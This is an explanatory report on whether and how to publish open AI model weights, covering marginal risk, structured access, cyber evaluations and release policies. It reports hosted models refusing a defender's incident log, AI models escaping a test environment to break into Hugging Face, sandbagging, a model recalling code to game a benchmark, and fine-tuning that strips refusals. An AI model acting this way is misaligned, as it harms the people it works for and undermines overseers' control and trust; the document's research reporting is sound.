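The loss must also continue for as long as people use the model. If it ended after three periods, and the developer still never published a model it had found dangerous, the threshold would be about 9.7. Finally, the new model must have no equivalent that is already public. If it has one, holding back the new model prevents little of the harm.

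The inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate p or l precisely for a real model, so the comparison is more useful than the exact thresholds. Over a wide range of possible losses, the same model is worth publishing immediately if the developer can withdraw it and worth delaying otherwise.

### What limits the damage in practice

Few people can run the largest models without a hosting company, which limits the damage from these models. If the hosts dropped such a model, ordinary users would lose access even though the weights were still online. Casper and colleagues note that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although it doesn't stop people from using or sharing existing copies. A determined user could still rent machines, shrink the model through quantisation, or use it to train a smaller one. As computers get cheaper, more people will also be able to run the largest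 models themselves.

Old models become less attractive as better ones appear, but they can still be good enough to cause harm. The Stable Diffusion archive describes version 1.5 as several major generations behind and kept partly for testing older software. Yet Stanford singled out an older Stable Diffusion model for explicit imagery when newer image generators were already available.

Defences can also reduce the loss over time. Tse and colleagues cite better cybersecurity, public education about disinformation, and checks by DNA suppliers on the sequences customers order. They would set the acceptable level of risk by how well society can withstand the harm when the model is released, and they note that defenders can use open models too. Whether this lowers overall risk depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

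The speed of that process probably varies by type of harm. Once a software company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, an old model's ability to exploit it is of little use. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, remain dangerous until suppliers screen their orders reliably or doctors have an effective vaccine or treatment.

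## What does publishing weights add to scrutiny, defence and competition?

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study how it works internally, and lets anyone with suitable hardware use it without the developer's permission. Advocates say this makes AI safer and cheaper. These benefits arise because the developer gives up control of the model, which is also why the developer cannot recall it. Closed models can provide some of the same benefits if the developer offers the right kind of access.

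### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on some Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

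The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own models or paying top prices for every task. It says they also give customers control of their data and more suppliers to choose from. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared data.

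Press reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining the letter. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 organisations. PPC Land reported 77 by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August and noted that Microsoft had coordinated the letter. Microsoft's August copy lists 273. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

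Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks it hardly matters whether those models are open. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks. He says open models may carry more risk of such attacks, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals.

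Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He also wants safety tests to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case, but disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter makes a slightly more cautious claim, that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. The larger disagreement is about timing. The letter favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants evidence before publication. Amodei has the stronger position because nobody can withdraw a published model, although a harm demonstrated in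 a pre-release test might meet both standards.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and many smaller signatories build products with them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open ones can undercut. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal. But his measures on chips and distillation would also slow Chinese rivals.

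Google and OpenAI's support is harder to interpret. Both depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, so their support partly goes against their interests. But both also publish some open models, and signing didn't commit them to anything.

### Research that needs the weights

A researcher using a hosted model usually sees only the text it returns. Some services also return the model's probabilities for possible next words, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that many don't, and that the methods for calculating them aren't transparent. Someone with the weights can see all the probabilities, as well as the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.

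Interpretability researchers use activations to work out how a model arrives at its answers. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a question, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, those activations helped produce the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) used this method on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to study how their reasoning shapes their answers. Outsiders couldn't do the same with OpenAI's o1, because its weights are private.

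Auditors can also use the weights to look for problems that ordinary questions miss. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks guided by gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would affect the output. A program can use gradients to find a jailbreak more efficiently than by trial and error. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally display.

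Access to a model's internals matters if the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), such access has proved most useful for uncovering these problems in open models, but outside evaluators hadn't yet piloted it on closed ones.

A local copy also lets researchers separate the model's own behavior from filters on the host's servers. *R1dacted* (2025) did this for political censorship in R1. It also tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 gave a stock answer favorable to China to 12.9% of them and refused 0.5%, a much lower rate than R1's. Selecting prompts that R1 tended to censor probably exaggerates the difference.

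Replicating an experiment requires a model that stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some hosts update models during an evaluation, or substitute weaker versions at busy times without telling anyone. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later.

Some of the research on R1 could have been done without the weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers. OpenAI kept this text hidden for o1, but a hosted service could have shown it to researchers. Some of R1's behaviour was also difficult to explain in the study because DeepSeek had not disclosed exactly what it trained the model on, and publishing the weights doesn't provide that information.

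Auditors can often learn what they need from queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit this kind of audit because queries are easy to repeat and show how the system behaves in practice. For example, an auditor may only need to submit many matched applications to check whether a hiring tool rates women lower than equally qualified men. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

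### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter compares open weights with open-source software, which became widely trusted partly because anyone could inspect it. A programmer who reads source code can find a faulty line and propose a correction. The maintainers check the correction and release an update.

Weights can't be read in this way. The file contains billions of numbers, and no single line makes the model explain how to prepare a poison when asked. Researchers have to run experiments to infer what the numbers do. Publishing the weights still lets many more people test a model, but they may not be able to tell why it failed a test or whether a correction has removed the cause.

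Corrections to open-weight models also spread differently from software updates. Many people neglect security updates, but they usually have a reason to install them, because the flaws put their own systems at risk. Users of a dangerous model often lack that reason to switch to a corrected version, because the model mostly harms other people.

The comparison works better for flaws that hurt the user, such as a tendency to write insecure code. It also works for general knowledge about models, because a weakness outsiders find in one model can help developers test the next.

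### Structured access for researchers

A developer can offer some of these research benefits without publishing the weights. In structured access, approved researchers work on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's machines. For example, a researcher might submit a program, and the developer's server would run it on the model and return the activations or gradients. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure research rooms and legal agreements to prevent leaks. The table, adapted from their comparison, shows what each arrangement allows.

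| Method | Queries only | Structured access to internals | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests and hand-written jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability research on activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to find hidden abilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study of training data and methods | No | Only if the developer shares them | Only if the developer shares them |
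| Copying the model | No | No | Yes |

In principle, then, researchers give up only their own copy of the weights. They might even learn more than they would from published weights, because a developer that won't release its training data publicly may be willing to show it to a few auditors.

In practice, developers have offered much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders can often only send queries, at the developer's discretion. The fuller arrangements it identified included some private documents, versions of models that refuse fewer requests, and one interview with a staff member.

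Even a generous structured access programme can't replace everything that a copy of the weights provides. The developer decides who takes part, so a critic of the company might never get approval. It may also be able to see what participants are investigating, and it can end the arrangement or retire the model before anyone repeats the work. Participants also can't publish an improved version of the model, as independent groups did with R1 after removing its political censorship. Structured access is well suited to auditing a model too dangerous to publish, but less suited to open-ended research by people the developer doesn't know.

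### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

The clearest example of an open model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models they were, and needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the attacker had reached.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first gave the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work.

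Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of days. The log also contained references to stolen credentials, and none of that material left the company's systems.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders can't rely on tools that might refuse to examine malicious code or flag their account during an attack. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". Forlini (2026) reports both comments in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face is more restrained in its own disclosure, where it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

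Delangue's business depends on open models, and his company made the estimate of the time saved. But OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. OpenAI also says the attacking models were its own, with some of their refusals reduced for the test, so in this case an open model helped the defender but not the attacker.

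### Would vetted access have been enough?

Vetted access to a closed model might have been enough if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes that relaxed safeguards for approved security work. OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis and threat hunting in June, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. Anthropic's rules in July covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. They let users apply to have blocks lifted on some risky defensive work, but not on activities such as mass data theft. Approval would probably have helped with Opus, although the safeguards might still have blocked parts of the log.

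Anthropic has since widened its programme. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* rules, updated in October 2026, the basic tier includes incident response and is open to individuals as well as companies. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days, which is quick for an identity check but slow for a company under attack. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises security teams to get approved before they need access.

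Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that nobody drawing up a list of approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. His objection is stronger against invitation-only programmes than against those where any security team can apply. However, Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, a serious drawback when the data may include live passwords, and it reserves the right to withdraw access.

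A government can also cut off access. After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Running an open model on its own machines lets a company avoid these problems, but it takes preparation. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to start using one at short notice, but a hospital might not.

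One investigation isn't enough to show that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can download GLM-5.2 just as easily. Brockman expects open models with strong hacking skills to make the threat significantly worse, though his company sells closed models. At least in cybersecurity, defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Amodei thinks defence may be much harder in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. If he is right, the Hugging Face case is little help in deciding whether to publish a model with advanced biological skills.

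### Price, privacy and dependence on a few firms

A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and pay only for the computing. It can keep confidential records in-house, adapt the model to its work and use the same version for as long as it likes. The inability to recall a model is an advantage here, because neither Z.ai nor any government could have remotely switched off Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2.

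It's less clear how far open weights spread power. Few organisations can run the largest models, so many customers depend on a hosting company instead of a model developer. They still benefit from competition, because several hosts can offer the same model and customers can switch between them. But they have to trust the host with their data and don't have the local control that the letter promises. Smaller models that fit on hardware customers already own give them more independence.

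Users also depend on developers to keep publishing. A company that has built its business on one family of open models can keep its current copy, but it can't make the developer release the next model. A popular open model can also be a single point of failure, which is how the letter describes a few closed models.

Some advocates are more concerned about political power than prices, and fear that a handful of companies will control a technology everyone needs. Open weights limit what those companies can withhold, as long as the open models are good enough substitutes. But open weights don't restrain a company or state that keeps its best models private, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

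### Would American restraint leave the field to China?

The letter warns that restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that US rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in developing them. Users would then rely more on Chinese developers, whose models would keep any behaviour trained into them, such as R1's evasive answers on political subjects, unless someone removed it.

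This is a good argument for letting American companies publish models no more capable than the Chinese ones already available, because users could download those instead. It's a much weaker argument for publishing an American model more capable than any already public, because attackers and Chinese developers could download it too.

The argument is also weaker against safety testing than against a ban, because a model that passes can still be published. Amodei's proposal would cover capable models from every country, but he acknowledges that it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to work. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible, since China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. If only American developers had to test their models, they would bear the cost and delay, and dangerous Chinese models could still reach the public.

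## How much risk does one more open model add?

The risk that a release adds depends on what people could already do without it. If attackers can download an equally capable model, one more gives them little. Researchers call the added part marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 100 criminal groups try to break into company networks each year and 10% succeed, for a total of 10 break-ins. A new open model attracts 20 more groups and raises the success rate to 12%, bringing the total to 14.4. The model's marginal risk is 4.4 break-ins a year. But if a slightly weaker open model had already raised the total to 14, the new model would add only 0.4. In this invented example, the choice of baseline changes the same model's marginal risk more than tenfold.

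### Six steps, applied to cyberattacks

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their examples was using AI to find exploitable flaws in software.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
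3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. They doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because looking for flaws is also ordinary defensive work and a host may struggle to tell the two apart.
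5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. They can use the same models to test code and explain malware, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep having better tools, would use them, and would not face a dramatic shift in favor of attackers as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for faked sexual images of real people. Open image models ran on a phone or laptop, users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and there had already been victims.

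They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't establish by themselves that open models had increased the risk. A missing step doesn't show that the risk is low, either.

Steps 4 and 6 of the cyber example are now out of date because open models can write working exploits. Step 1 also needs more detail than developers usually give. Zhang would describe an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A well-funded gang without skilled hackers could gain a lot from a model that works unaided, while an intelligence agency might gain almost nothing from it.

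Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to release a model, because the method leaves out the benefits and covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI focused its tests of gpt-oss on marginal risk before releasing the model in August 2025. Developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

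OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They then used the company's own training methods to alter gpt-oss-120b as this attacker might. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it largely kept its general abilities.

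They also trained a biology version to answer expert questions, find errors in laboratory protocols and search the web. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The testers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

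Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version passed the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

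In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model remained below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code offline, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

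"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Two of the comparisons have biases that run in opposite directions. The testers didn't retrain the other open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. In biology, the testers used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had, to represent the most that an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. A real attacker might have got much less, in which case an open model that matched o3 would add more risk than the comparison suggests.

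One biology result also counts somewhat against the conclusion. Even the unaltered gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on a new test, for which biologists wrote questions about protocols that they had carried out themselves and that weren't available online. This was arguably the test closest to practical laboratory work and the hardest to pass by recalling published answers.

Much stronger open models have appeared since then, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so releasing gpt-oss for the first time today would add very little risk. But the tests don't measure the risk from the newer models, and Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

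### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models roughly indicates how soon attackers could download an ability that only hosted models have today. Estimates of this lag differ because testers measure different things.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI has less confidence in the higher figure because it has fewer tests of this kind. Through most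 of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a later American estimate for GLM-5.3.

| What the testers measured | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
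| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber capability (US government estimate) | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |

On Raschka's broader index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only about two months.

When closed models are improving quickly, an open model that is only a short time behind can still be much less capable. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a network attack test called "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2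 and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

A low price can also add risk. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a small budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model, even though both models have the same score on these tasks.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

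Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a critical assessment by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues. They compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because it could build complete exploits by itself, and report that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious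 actors can do, and acknowledge that it can help defenders too.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome software in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks. Working with human researchers, it also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

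Comparing GLM-5.3 with other open models is a better way to judge marginal risk than comparing it with Mythos Preview, which attackers couldn't download. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the harder test. This suggests that GLM-5.3 gave attackers something new, although its four successes in 100 tasks are a small number to rely on.

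Most of the added risk comes from publishing the weights of a model as capable as GLM-5.3, rather than from the weak safeguards Anthropic complained about. Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy that refused only 6% of harmful requests. They could probably have weakened stronger refusals too, since current ones rarely survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Better safeguards would still have helped with the version that Z.ai hosts.

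Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, as Tom's Hardware points out, is preparing to go public. But independent testers have supported its main claim. CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 on 17 September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag also fits Anthropic's comparison, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

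Irregular, an AI security company, then ran GLM-5.3's published weights through 13 multistage attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular has seen so far from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of tests weren't identical.

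Irregular also found evidence that some scores may overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could reveal the planted flaw. Sometimes the model had already found the flaw, and the remembered code only confirmed it. Irregular has observed the same behavior in closed models, so the bias may affect comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects the scores themselves.

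Tom's Hardware objected that running an altered copy of the full model takes an enormous amount of computing power. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In Anthropic's test, that version combined two known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Because the flaws were already known, the exploit would mainly threaten people who hadn't updated their software.

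The software around a model also affects what it can do. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports the view of Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, that much of the danger lies in this "harness", which lets a model run code and use files. Someone could build a better harness after the release, which would make the same weights more dangerous than the original tests indicated.

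### Measured capability and observed harm

These experiments measure what models can do in a laboratory. AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. For a release to cause harm, someone must also choose to use the model, get past real defences and do damage that they couldn't have done without it.

The clearest documented harm comes from open image models, where the evidence includes actual victims as well as test scores. People were already faking sexual images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned models made it much easier for non-experts, and Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents. People have also used altered image models to make child sexual abuse material.

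There is less evidence about language models. Drawing on security analyses by AI companies, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. They also find many documented cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and sexual images, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

Evidence from AI companies probably undercounts the misuse of open models, because the companies have no records of what people do with private copies. The victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. A low number of known cases would therefore be only weak evidence that open models are rarely misused. But it would also be a mistake to assume that hidden misuse is widespread, since nobody can check without those records.

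In biology, the concern rests mainly on tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Those studies used much weaker models than today's. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers were adding safeguards to new models by 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. These results are a good reason for caution, but they don't show how many more attacks a release would cause.

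Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still consider it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

### The moving baseline

Marginal risk can look small at every release while the total keeps growing. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds no more than 5% to the current risk, and each new model adds exactly that much. After n releases, the risk is:

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

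| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study of gpt-oss that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a high or critical level, even if no single release added much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with earlier open releases as a reason to publish the next one.

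Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some confidence intervals in the gpt-oss tests were several percentage points wide. A developer that publishes whenever it can't distinguish its model from existing ones could miss a small increase every time, even if it tests honestly.

Competition can have a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards. Under such a policy, one careless company lowers the standard for the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a worse version, in which companies count models they expect their rivals to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

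Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. He may be right about any one developer or country. But if every developer releases its models for this reason, together they help make his prediction true.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions, such as whether to hold back a model when an equally dangerous one is already public. In the example, canceling only the tenth release would reduce the final risk by less than 5%. The objection is that nobody decides on the whole series, even when most people would have rejected a 63% increase proposed at the start.

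The example also assumes that defences never improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, ten releases would leave it about 2% lower than at the start. With open models now only months behind closed ones, defenders may not have time to make such improvements between releases.

### Fixing the baseline

One remedy is to measure every model against a baseline that doesn't rise when someone publishes another model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which attackers have no language models. Researchers describe an attack step by step and estimate its chance of success and the damage from historical cases, statistics and expert judgment. They then repeat the estimates for attackers who use AI, and the difference is the added risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this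 method to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company.

With a fixed baseline and a limit of 25%, a regulator in the earlier example would notice the problem at the fifth release. But a world without AI becomes harder to estimate as attackers and defenders both come to depend on it. The comparison also attributes to the newest model some harm that older models already make possible.

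Developers could report both the total increase in risk since a fixed baseline and the increase caused by the new model. If the total is too high but the new model adds almost nothing, blocking it would achieve little, and money for defences might do more good. If both are high, the case for withholding the weights is strong.

The added risk should be stated as an amount of harm as well as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the same 5% rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes converting companies' cyber thresholds into additional expected harm per year, with separate estimates for different ways of releasing a model. A developer could then compare the expected harm from a public download with that from a restricted service. The proposal's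 figures are illustrative guesses, and better ones would require data on real incidents and tests of how well safeguards work.

Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which later changes should trigger a new evaluation, since a comparison on release day can't show how much harm a model will eventually cause. For an open model, a new evaluation can't undo the release, but it could warn defenders and affect the decision about the next model.

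They would also match the amount of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model ahead of the best closed ones would get the most intensive review and an outside audit, while one well behind would need only simplified testing. This saves effort on models that add little risk, but it brings back the problem of a moving baseline. As closed models improve, a model well behind them could be more dangerous than one that would have needed a full audit a year earlier. Setting a fixed capability level above which every model gets a full review would prevent this.

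All these remedies work better if developers share a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they currently use different baselines, including human performance. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and report very different marginal risks. A company can also choose a baseline that makes its model look safe.

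## Who checks a model before its weights are published?

In most cases the developer checks its own model and decides for itself whether to publish the weights. European law requires safety work on the most capable open models, but not official approval before release. The US government's voluntary review apparently leaves open models out. The Chinese government could stop a release, but it has no published rule for when it would. Outsiders can test the weights once they are public, but by then it is too late to withhold them. Outsiders can also rarely see how a company reached its decision.

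### DeepSeek's policy

Until recently, some of the main publishers of open weights had no public procedure for checking their models. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek may have been testing privately. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results.

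DeepSeek published a policy on its website on 3 December 2026. The Chinese title, given in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, describes the document as a summary, so the company's internal rules may be more detailed.

1. DeepSeek assesses a new model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.
2. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models of any kind, and assigns a level from L1 to L3.
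3. It tests candidates for download without service-level safeguards, since that is how other people could run them.
4. It decides separately whether to host the model and whether to publish the weights.
5. An ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 or L3.

The table combines the conditions from IT之家 and *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026). A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

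| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails and committee approval, with a staged release considered |
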